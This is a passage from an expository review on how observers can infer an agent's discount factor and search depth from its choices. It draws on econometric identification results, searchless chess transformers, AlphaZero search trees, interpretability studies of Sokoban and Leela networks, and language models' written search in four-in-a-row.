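Economists reached a similar result earlier. They use *dynamic discrete choice models* to study people and firms that repeatedly choose among a few options that affect their later situation. In a well-known 1987 example, John Rust modeled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. These models usually attribute unexplained variation in choices to random changes in utility that the economist can't see. Under the standard assumption about how those changes are distributed, the models give the softmax choice rule.

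In such a model, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can fit the data perfectly if paired with the right utilities. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), trace this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with making the general point in 1993. Many researchers have therefore just assumed a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

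Economists get around the problem with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something changes an agent's future prospects without changing its immediate utility. Abbring and Daljord describe an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 percent of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. Late in the year, a patient just below $2,510 pays the same for the next prescription as one far below it, but is about to face much higher prices. A forward-looking patient would cut back before reaching that threshold, while a myopic one would cut back only after crossing it. The control positions described earlier also change a later consequence without changing the immediate one.

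Many economists had assumed that one such restriction was enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it generally leaves a set of possible values, which is finite once values very close to 1 are ruled out. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. Different values can fit because the same choices could reflect a slight response to a large change in the agent's prospects or a strong response to a small one, and the size of the change itself depends on the discount factor.

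In some situations, the equation for the discount factor has only one solution. One example is a decision that wipes out the effects of the past, such as replacing an engine, which resets its mileage to zero. The future value of that decision doesn't depend on the old mileage. The exclusion restriction must still be true. For the buses, it would require running costs to be the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable.

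A known final period also helps, because nothing comes after it and choices there reflect only immediate utilities. If those utilities are the same one period earlier, choices in that earlier period then show how much the agent cares about what comes next. A tester can use the same idea in the waiting example by offering the 2 units and the prize with no delay on either. The patient agent would take the 2 units, because the prize is worth only 1.4 to it, while the impatient agent would take the prize, which is worth 9 to it.

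Some choices contain no information about the horizon. Abbring and Daljord describe a firm that can enter and leave a market for free. Such a firm does best by maximizing its current profit in each period, whatever its discount factor. A test of an agent's horizon therefore has to include choices that affect what the agent can get later.

The form of the randomness also matters. In the waiting example, suppose the agent follows a softmax rule, and its temperature and valuation of the prize don't change with the delay. Lengthening the delay from 2 steps to 3 then lowers the log-odds of waiting by γ times as much as lengthening it from 1 step to 2. The observer can therefore calculate γ from choice frequencies at three delays, without knowing R or the temperature. But this relies on the softmax rule being right. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the distribution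 of the randomness is essentially unrestricted, every discount factor is possible again.

A discount factor may be hard to estimate in practice even when unlimited data would reveal it. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies agents that multiply the value of all future rewards by an extra factor β, in addition to discounting by δ at each step. Rewards at the next step then have a weight of βδ, and those one step later have a weight of βδ². Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs, but with realistic amounts of data, researchers can estimate the product βδ precisely and not β and δ separately. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals, or for agents that choose to restrict their own later options, because these are more direct signs of present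 bias.

### Which variations to use

| What the tester varies or knows | What it can reveal | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of known relative value | The discount factor, once the tester also varies the delay | The agent cares about the payoffs and nothing else about the options |
| Delays alone | A range of combinations of γ and R, or γ itself if choices are noisy | For γ itself, the right model of the noise and a prize whose value doesn't depend on the delay |
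| Several payoffs and delays together | Whether the agent discounts exponentially, hyperbolically or with a cutoff | Payoffs keep gaining value as they grow, or the tester can shrink the immediate reward |
| Environments | The reward, if the tester knows the discount factor | The reward stays the same and actions have varied effects |
| Agents known to share a goal | Both the reward and the discount factors, in small problems with three agents | The agents differ only in how they discount |

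Knowing the relative value of the payoffs helps most, because the tester then needs only one agent and a simple set of choices. A tester who doesn't know what the agent values can start with choices between immediate rewards, then add delays to the same rewards. If the tester can't control the payoffs, it makes more sense to vary the environment or compare agents.

Using more than one of these methods also helps the tester catch mistakes. If the tester estimates a γ of 0.9 from doubling the payoff and 0.6 from the choice frequencies at different delays, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Agreement between the estimates is less conclusive, since Abbring and Daljord show that a false restriction can sometimes fit the data perfectly and give the wrong discount factor.

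## When do shallow and deep search produce the same moves?

Even if a tester knows an agent's exact goal, such as winning a board game, they may be unable to work out its search depth from its moves, because a better heuristic function can take the place of deeper search.

For example, suppose a heuristic function h gives these scores to the positions after two possible moves and after the opponent's replies.

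| Move | h right after the move | h after each reply | Value passed back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 or 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 or 5 | 2 |

An agent that searches one ply plays A, and an agent that searches two plies plays B. But a one-ply agent also plays B if its heuristic function gives 0 to the position after A and 2 to the position after B. Randomness in the choices doesn't help the tester distinguish this agent from the two-ply agent. Under a softmax choice rule with a temperature of 1, both play B 88 percent of the time.

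The same replacement works at any depth. Let hₖ(s) be the value of position s after minimax backup of h through k further plies. An agent that searches d plies with h picks the move whose resulting position has the best value of h₍d−1₎. A one-ply agent with h₍d−1₎ as its heuristic compares the same values, so it makes the same choice in every position, and even unlimited data could not distinguish the two agents. Searches of intermediate depth can also match. For example, a seven-ply search with h chooses the same moves as a three-ply search with h₄.

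A deeper search can also sometimes choose the same moves as a shallower one. If a two-ply agent's heuristic function gives 3 to both positions after A and 1 to both positions after B, the agent plays A, like the original one-ply agent. This can fail in games where different moves lead to the same position, because that position can have only one score.

A depth-separating position therefore measures search depth only if the tester knows the heuristic function, at least roughly. Otherwise it measures behavioral lookahead.

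For most games, the replacement heuristic function is too large to write out as a table. Even for four-in-a-row, a table with one byte for each unfinished position would take up 12 million gigabytes. The equivalence is a practical problem only if something much smaller can approximate the backed-up scores, as neural networks can in chess.

### Chess programs that don't search

*Amortized planning* means making the choices a search would make without searching at decision time, because training has stored the search's results in a policy or value function. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well this works in chess. They had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluate every legal move in each position from 10 million online games, for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have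 taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the scores.

The network predicts a score for every legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. The program is the one-ply agent from the example, with a heuristic that approximates the results of Stockfish's search. The table compares the largest network (270 million parameters) with other programs that Ruoss and colleagues tested. A program solved a puzzle only if it found the whole sequence of moves.

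| Program | Searches past the next position? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) | Average time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0 | 127 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4 | 57 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9 | 117 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 | 293 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 | 1,525 |
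| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 | 116 |

A tester who saw only the results could not tell which programs search, even though search clearly helps AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Leela's value network without search was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, and solved slightly more puzzles. Memorized positions can't explain the transformer's puzzle score, because fewer than 2 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

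The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, which means it would score about 9 percent against it. Because it received only the current position, it could not detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also gave all forced wins the same top score, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all looked certain to win. A chess master who reviewed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

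The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, a result Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in games with long time limits.

Later networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network to predict which moves Leela's tree search would favor. When it scored the position after each legal move, it reached 2466 Elo and solved 97.2 percent of puzzles, compared with 2299 and 94.2 percent for the older transformer in the same tests. When it picked a move directly from the current position, without evaluating any that could follow, it still reached 2374 Elo and used less than a fiftieth of the older transformer's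 computation per move.

Miłosz and colleagues further trained a network of this kind through self-play without search. Its accuracy on puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77 to 81 percent. Such a checkmate takes seven plies, so a tester who used these puzzles to distinguish deep search from shallow search would conclude that the network usually looks seven plies ahead.

Adding search to a weaker network may not make it as strong as a better network without search. In games against Stockfish reported in *CHSM8* (2026), ChessLFM improved from 1687 to 2001 Elo with a depth-3 search, which took about 30 times as long per move. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks, which has 9 million parameters and used no search, was rated 2403 on the same scale.

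These networks' errors don't always follow the order that limited search would produce. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate in one move. The network that Miłosz and colleagues started with gave the winning move a probability of 28.8 percent and another move 35.8 percent. A one-ply search that checked for checkmate would never make this mistake. But such a mistake doesn't prove that an agent isn't searching, since the four-in-a-row model searches and still misses some immediate wins.

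"Searchless" here means that the program doesn't build a tree of positions. Something like search may still happen inside the network. Miłosz and colleagues cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of this in one of Leela's networks. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that networks with more layers could do more steps of this kind of computation. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with 2 layers, 41 percent with 4, 80 percent with 8 and 81 percent with 16, with no further improvement at 32. Such a network might have an internal search depth, but an observer couldn't see it in the network's moves.

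### When looking further changes nothing

Depth is also impossible to recover if deeper search never changes the best move. Suppose the replies to A in the first example led to scores of 5 and 8, and the replies to B led to 1 and 2. A one-ply search scores A at 3 and B at 1, and a two-ply search scores them at 5 and 1, so both agents play A. If they choose with some randomness, the two-ply agent plays A more often at the same temperature, but doubling its temperature makes the two agents play A equally often.

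In many standard tests of reinforcement learning, an agent can find the best moves without searching deeply. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analyzed 155 environments from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles, all without chance events and lasting 10 to 200 steps. For each possible action, they calculated the average total reward from taking it and then acting at random until the end. Always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 of the 155.

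This led them to define the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps an agent must search exhaustively if it evaluates the positions at the end of the search by random play. The full definition also counts the number of random playouts needed. If the agent searches k steps, has A possible actions at each step and needs m playouts for each sequence, the effective horizon is

H = k + log m / log A,

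using whichever k gives the lowest total. With 3 actions, one step of search and 81 playouts, H is 1 + 4 = 5. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, it is at most 10.2. A later paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments that involve chance.

H differs from the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), which measures discounting. H can be low even when late rewards matter, because the random playouts continue to the end. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which moving every reward to the final step leaves H unchanged. The average result of random play is a heuristic function that includes distant rewards, and in those 104 environments it makes one step of search as good as a complete search.

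An agent that plays perfectly in one of the 104 environments may therefore be searching to the end or only comparing these averages, since both methods would produce the same actions apart from ties. The other 51 environments are better for detecting deeper search, although an agent with a better heuristic function could need to search only one step there too.

### What the four-in-a-row estimates depend on

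Van Opheusden and colleagues could estimate depth in four-in-a-row because they fixed the general form of the heuristic function and the search. Their estimates of 4 to 6 plies depend on those choices to different degrees.

The model adds random noise to every score, and the researchers set its variance to 1. They could not have estimated it, because doubling the noise, the feature weights and the pruning threshold together leaves every choice probability the same. Both versions build the same trees, so the depth estimate doesn't change. But the weights are meaningful only relative to the noise, so if a player's weights seem to double with practice, the player may instead have become half as noisy.

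The stopping rule matters more. Suppose the model settles on a move after 40 rounds of search and then runs for another 60 without changing its choice. It would have played the same move if it had stopped at round 40, but the extra rounds may lengthen the principal variation. This is why the depth estimates fell under a smarter stopping rule. We can't tell from a player's moves alone when it stopped searching.

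The most serious problem is that players may use features that the model leaves out. For example, a player can win by making two threats at once, because the opponent can block only one. A player can find such a move by searching three plies, through the block and the winning reply, or with one ply after learning to recognize the pattern. If practice teaches people such patterns and the model has no feature for them, the estimated search depth may rise as they improve, even if they search no deeper.

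Practice could reduce search in people. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "plan-until-habit" model, in which a person searches to some depth and then relies on values stored from past experience. With training, the model shifts from planning toward habit.

Van Opheusden and colleagues accept that extra features are theoretically impossible to rule out, but reply that the link between depth and expertise doesn't depend on one version of the model. The correlation between planning depth and playing strength was 0.62 in the main model, and it remained strong in all 22 versions they could use for this test, including one that searches every branch to the same depth.

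This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the details of the search. It is weaker evidence about missing features, because only one of the alternative models adds a new pattern to the heuristic function, and a feature missing from all the models could bias them in the same direction. The time-pressure experiment helps with this problem, because a few extra seconds raised the estimated depth without giving people a chance to learn new shapes. These results make it likely that stronger players search deeper, but they don't settle whether the typical depth is five plies or three.

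### What can break the equivalence

A tester can rule out the one-ply explanation by limiting what the heuristic function can contain. Suppose two positions have the same number of pairs and threes, but only one lets Black make a double threat on the next turn. A heuristic function that counts only pairs and threes must give them the same score. If a player reliably prefers the position with the double threat, a tester who is confident that the player counts only these patterns can conclude that the player is searching. That confidence is reasonable for a simple program with a known heuristic function, but less so for people, especially experienced ones.

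It isn't reasonable to assume that a large neural network is a restricted heuristic function. Lin and colleagues found features inside Leela's network that respond to threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen and to checks that will lead to the loss of a rook or queen. Their descriptions of these features matched only about 70 percent of the cases they checked, so the features may mean something slightly different. But they seem to summarize what will happen a few plies later, which a restricted heuristic function must not do.

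Changing the rules is a better test, because search can use a new rule immediately, while stored values still reflect the old rules. Suppose a new rule in the first example bans the reply to A that scores 0. The opponent's only remaining reply scores 4, so a two-ply agent that understands the rule switches from B to A. The one-ply agent with stored scores of 0 and 2 keeps playing B until it gets more training.

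The change has to affect what follows from a move, not just how much an outcome is worth. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the *successor representation*, a stored prediction of how often each later state will follow from the current one. If a distant reward changes, an agent can combine the new reward with these predictions and change its choice without a step-by-step search. This doesn't work if a route closes, because the stored predictions are then wrong.

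Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network played much worse from unfamiliar starting positions. Its online rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything.

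These results fit the idea that search adapts better than stored values, but two details make the evidence less clear. First, the size of the drop depends on the opponent. On a public chess site, against a mix of people and programs, the same network was about as strong in Chess960 as in standard chess, with ratings of 1571 and 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings, so the shuffled pieces hurt both sides. Second, the network's opponents in Horde had the new rules built in, but the network could not learn them before the games. An agent that searched with the old rules would also have played badly.

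Networks can also handle some unfamiliar positions without searching. Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data all positions with extra queens or other pieces, or with two bishops of the same player on the same color of square. The network still solved 54.7 percent of puzzles with these features, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles. On random boards crowded with up to 15 knights, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2 percent of the time. A small change to the positions may therefore fail to reveal that a network relies on stored values, while an extreme change could also make a searching program's heuristic function useless.

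A rule change can be informative about a large network if the network can take in the new rule and the tester has good reason to think its training didn't include similar rules. The second condition is hard to check from outside, and it matters because a network trained on thousands of rule variants could have learned to adjust its scores to a new rule without searching.

Varying the thinking time can also help, because an agent that searches can go deeper with more time, while a network that answers in a single pass can't use the extra time. If an agent's choices improve with more time, it must be using the additional computation, but it could be reducing random errors or checking for things it overlooked rather than searching deeper. If its choices don't improve, it may have searched enough already. This test works for neural networks only when their computation can vary, as in programs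 that combine a network with search.

Response times in people gave the four-in-a-row model some support, but they are much less useful for neural networks. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter transformer, which did no search, varied more in its response times than their version of Stockfish, which did. The transformer took an average of 57 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 117, while Stockfish had a limit of 1.5 seconds per position and used almost exactly that time for every move. Average times can also mislead, as with Leela, which took about 117 milliseconds per move both with search and without it because the version without search evaluated every legal move separately.

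## What do tests on game-playing AI with known search show?

Researchers can check an estimate of a game-playing program's search depth against the search itself, which they can't do with a person. A program like AlphaZero builds its search tree in memory, so a researcher can record how deep the tree goes on each move or fix the amount of search in advance. Some other programs are neural networks that don't build a tree, but a researcher can examine their activations and change them to see what happens.

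### Depth read from the search tree

AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that has two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability before any search, and the *value* predicts the result of the game. The program runs a number of simulations on each turn. Each one starts at the present position and moves down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest

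Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far in the tree below the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, and c is a constant. N is the number of earlier simulations that continued from this position, and n is the number of those that chose this move. The simulation ends by adding a new position to the tree, evaluating it and updating the averages above it.

The policy therefore largely determines which moves the search examines. With c = 1 and N = 100, the second term for an untried move is 1 if P is 0.1, but only 0.1 if P is 0.01. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the search will soon try the first move but may leave the second untried for a long time.

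*Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measures planning depth in 497 AlphaZero-type agents that play four-in-a-row, reading it directly from their search trees instead of inferring it from moves. Depth rose during training even though the number of simulations stayed the same. The policy had become more concentrated on a few moves, so the agents used their simulations to extend a few lines of play instead of starting many.

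A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a search adds 100 positions to its tree, filling each ply before starting the next. If it considers 10 moves in every position, it puts 10 positions at the first ply and 90 at the second, so the tree is two plies deep. If it considers only 2 moves, the same amount of computation produces a tree six plies deep, with 62 positions filling the first five plies and 38 at the sixth.

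Even with a perfectly accurate estimate of depth, a tester couldn't work out how much an agent had computed. In the fits to human players by van Opheusden and colleagues, estimated depth mostly tracked the number of rounds of search. In Zheng and colleagues' agents, greater depth came from a policy that had learned which moves to ignore. Someone who fitted the model of human play to these agents' moves might wrongly conclude that they searched for more rounds as training went on.

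Zheng and colleagues also found that policy quality contributed most to playing strength, and that added depth mattered less later in training. Although depth and strength both rose, most of the improvement did not come from looking further ahead.

No published study appears to have fitted the human model to the moves of engines whose search depth is known and compared the estimated depths with the real trees. The maze test by Jacob and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because its simulated agents followed the same model that was fitted to their behavior. The most useful test on engines would vary the number of simulations while keeping the policy fixed, then vary the policy while keeping the number of simulations fixed, and see which change shifts the estimate. Without such a test, the human estimates of 4 to 6 plies have no independent check.

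### Strong agents that miss forced wins

*Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero* (Lin, Lake and Ma, 2024) tested similar agents on 92 four-in-a-row positions, designed so that the player to move could force a win within five moves by making a series of threats. The eight best agents were rated an average of 90 Elo points above the strongest human player in the comparison, but the agents missed the forced win 45 percent of the time. In some positions they blocked the opponent's pieces when they should have been building their own threats.

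A later workshop version by Lin, Lake and Ma reports a 93 percent failure rate. The two figures differ too much to treat either as precise, but both are surprisingly high for agents this strong. The earlier paper compares the agents with people only in playing strength, so it doesn't show that people would have solved more of the puzzles.

These agents search, so their failures can't mean that they don't look ahead. They may have failed because the policy gave the winning move a very low probability, so the search hardly explored it. Concentrating on likely moves lets a search follow them further ahead, but it can also make the search miss a short win that starts with an unlikely move.

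Lin, Lake and Ma's other results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The researchers looked in the network's activations for patterns that human players use. They found three-in-a-row but not two-in-a-row, even though pairs matter for building threats. When they supplemented both the policy and the value with a human-inspired heuristic function that included pairs, puzzle accuracy improved by 13 percent. Better guidance seems to have helped the agents find wins they had been missing.

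A tester might conclude from the puzzle results alone that the agents were short-sighted, or the opposite from their ratings alone. An agent can miss a forced win while searching other lines much more deeply, so a forced win can be misleading as a depth-separating position, even though it is a natural choice.

### Signs of planning in a network with no search routine

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in search routine or model of the game. They trained it mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries information from one step to the next. In the main version, it also passes information through the same three layers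 three times before each action.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behavior rather than its internal workings. They proposed that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more thinking time.

The network did well on all three. It solved 99 percent of new puzzles after a billion steps of training. When it trained on only 10,000 puzzles, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on the training ones. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller network of the same type. The training puzzles had four boxes, but performance fell by only 3.5 percent on puzzles with seven.

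To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a puzzle while its network kept processing the same board. The agent's success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5 percent, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

The first criterion is weak evidence of planning by itself, because an ordinary convolutional network with no recurrence also solved 92 percent of new puzzles. Improvement with extra thinking time is more specific evidence, because a network that only recalls stored responses shouldn't benefit from the extra time.

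*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines this effect in more detail. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In one example, the agent pushed its first box onto a target too early, but not when it had six thinking steps. A short-sighted planner would make this kind of mistake, since the agents in Guez and colleagues' study earned a reward for each box on a target and a larger one for finishing the puzzle.

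A tester still can't convert the network's thinking time into a search depth. The same paper found no correlation between thinking time and the number of positions that the A* search algorithm had to examine to solve the same puzzle.

### Plans inside the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type for the plans that its behavior suggested. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square on the board, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction.

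The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately. This suggests that thinking time helped the agent improve a plan, not just reduce random errors.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To check for this, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the agent's activations to represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would start on. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rate for these changes and for random changes of similar size.

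| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random change | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results are strong at every layer for walking. They are weaker for pushing boxes, especially in the first layer, but in the third layer the agent usually followed the box-pushing plan the researchers inserted.

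Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved every million steps during early training. The versions that benefited from extra thinking time were the ones whose plans the probes could read well. In this case, the behavioral test and the internal evidence agree closely. Extra thinking time helped the agent because it had learned to plan.

The internal evidence also suggests that the agent extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several routes at once, which would be very hard to infer from its moves. This conclusion rests mostly on individual examples, but it could explain why thinking time doesn't track how much searching A* does, since A* only searches forward. A search depth fitted to the agent's moves would be misleading, as it would be for the people who clicked on the ends of their routes first.

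### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela normally uses its network to guide a tree search, but the network can also choose moves by itself in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers future moves when it does this. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. Each solution was at least three plies long, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

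The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used *activation patching* to test how much the network's choice of move depended on the activations for a given square. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move, then copied that square's activations from the altered run into the original run.

The square where the player's piece would land at the third ply was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most important of the other squares, apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55. A probe also identified the third-ply move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained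 network.

Jenner and colleagues also found part of the path this information takes to the first move. One component of the network often carries information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

These experiments followed only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles that offered alternative lines. Interfering with the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also probed for later moves and found information about the fifth and seventh plies. The probe was much less accurate at the seventh ply, which seems to be near the network's limit.

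This result doesn't mean the network has a fixed search depth of seven, because the importance of a future move varied greatly with the type of position. Among three-ply puzzles, for example, the component Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved.

A chess program without a search routine can therefore still look ahead. The network's behavior in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues chose also suggests this, since it found moves whose value only becomes clear later. But they kept only puzzles that the network solved, so they couldn't see what happens inside it when it fails.

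### Finding the right move and playing another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the failures of the same Leela network. They applied its final output stage to the activations at earlier layers, which shows roughly what move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer favored the correct move but the network played a different one.

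To make sure that the correct move hadn't appeared by luck, they selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles in which the network could play the rest of the solution once it was given the first move. They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments, and the network still seemed to be looking ahead. Interfering with future moves had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles but followed the same pattern, and a probe could identify the move at the third ply with up to 79 percent accuracy.

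The last layers appear to override the solution because they favor safe play. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the same change the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change may work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the solution is so often a sacrifice.

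The internal evidence suggests that the network often looked past the sacrifice in these puzzles, found the follow-up and then played something safer. Behavior alone would have been misleading. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two moves, or three plies. A tester who saw the network miss them would probably conclude that it can't look three plies ahead. The tester might also plausibly guess that it stops searching when a line begins with a large loss, as people did in the experiment by Huys and colleagues.

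Lin, Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in a later Leela network, which rated another move slightly above an immediate checkmate in the position described earlier. The network had represented the bishop's support for the checkmating move. They traced the other move's higher rating to too much weight on defensive considerations connected with one pawn. This is a single case, but Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks.

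More varied behavioral evidence would have revealed the conflict. The network also predicts who will win from any position, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A tester with access to these predictions could see, without examining activations, that the network's choices didn't reflect everything it had computed. The full engine also recovered the correct moves when given more search.

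The network's behavioral lookahead in these puzzles was short, because its choice didn't respond to the win a few plies later. That result doesn't establish a limit on what the network can foresee, since a small change to one layer often made it play the winning move.

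## How far ahead do language models look when they choose a move?

Many language models write out a search before they answer, naming a candidate move, the opponent's likely reply, and perhaps a move after that. This gives researchers evidence they lack for silent human players and for Leela's network, but they still have to find out whether the written search determines the move. Chen and colleagues investigated this in four-in-a-row, which they chose partly because it is probably much rarer than chess in the models' training data.

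Twenty-seven language models, nearly all released in 2025, played in a tournament. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. On every turn, the model received the rules, the board as a line of text, and its color. The 14 models with complete reasoning traces had 9,696 in total.

Another language model, GPT-5, converted each trace into a search tree that contained only the moves named in the text. If a trace named one square with two possible replies and another square with none, the tree had two branches, one two plies deep and the other one ply deep. To check these trees, the researchers transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6 percent of them and the whole tree right in 75 percent, and its mistakes usually involved a single move, so transcription errors are unlikely to explain the results on depth.

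Most of the trees were shallow. The researchers measured the depth of the deepest branch on each turn and averaged these depths for each language model. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. A model at the bottom of this range hardly ever wrote down a reply by the opponent.

Language models that built larger search trees won more games. In an analysis of both depth and breadth, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, but depth did not. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because there were only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper. The clearest evidence that searching more helps comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more often at the higher of two reasoning-effort settings, though this comparison doesn't separate depth from breadth.

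### Four ways to get from a tree to a move

Chen and colleagues then fitted four choice models to the moves. All four use a heuristic function h with the same features as the human four-in-a-row model. They fitted the weights of h separately to each language model. In the table, s is the position after a candidate move, and s′ stands for the positions considered next in the trace.

| Choice model | Value V(s) | Moves it compares |
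|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | h(s) where the tree ends, otherwise min V(s′) at the opponent's turns and max V(s′) at the language model's | Those in the trace |
| Myopic | h(s) | Those in the trace |
| Discount | h(s) where the tree ends, otherwise (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × the same minimum or maximum | Those in the trace |
| No-tree | h(s) | All legal moves |

Each choice model turns the values into probabilities with a softmax rule.

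Suppose a trace includes moves A and B. The heuristic function scores the position after A as 2 and the position after B as 1. The trace also includes two replies to A, scored −1 and 3, but none to B. The myopic model ranks A above B, by 2 to 1. The full-tree model lowers A's value to −1 and ranks B higher. In the discount model, A is worth 2(1 − γ) − γ = 2 − 3γ, so B ranks higher once γ exceeds one third.

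The researchers fitted 13 of the 14 language models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it had produced too few usable trees. The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model did for all 13. When only one of the two predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. In the discount model, the fitted γ was close to zero for every language model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did.

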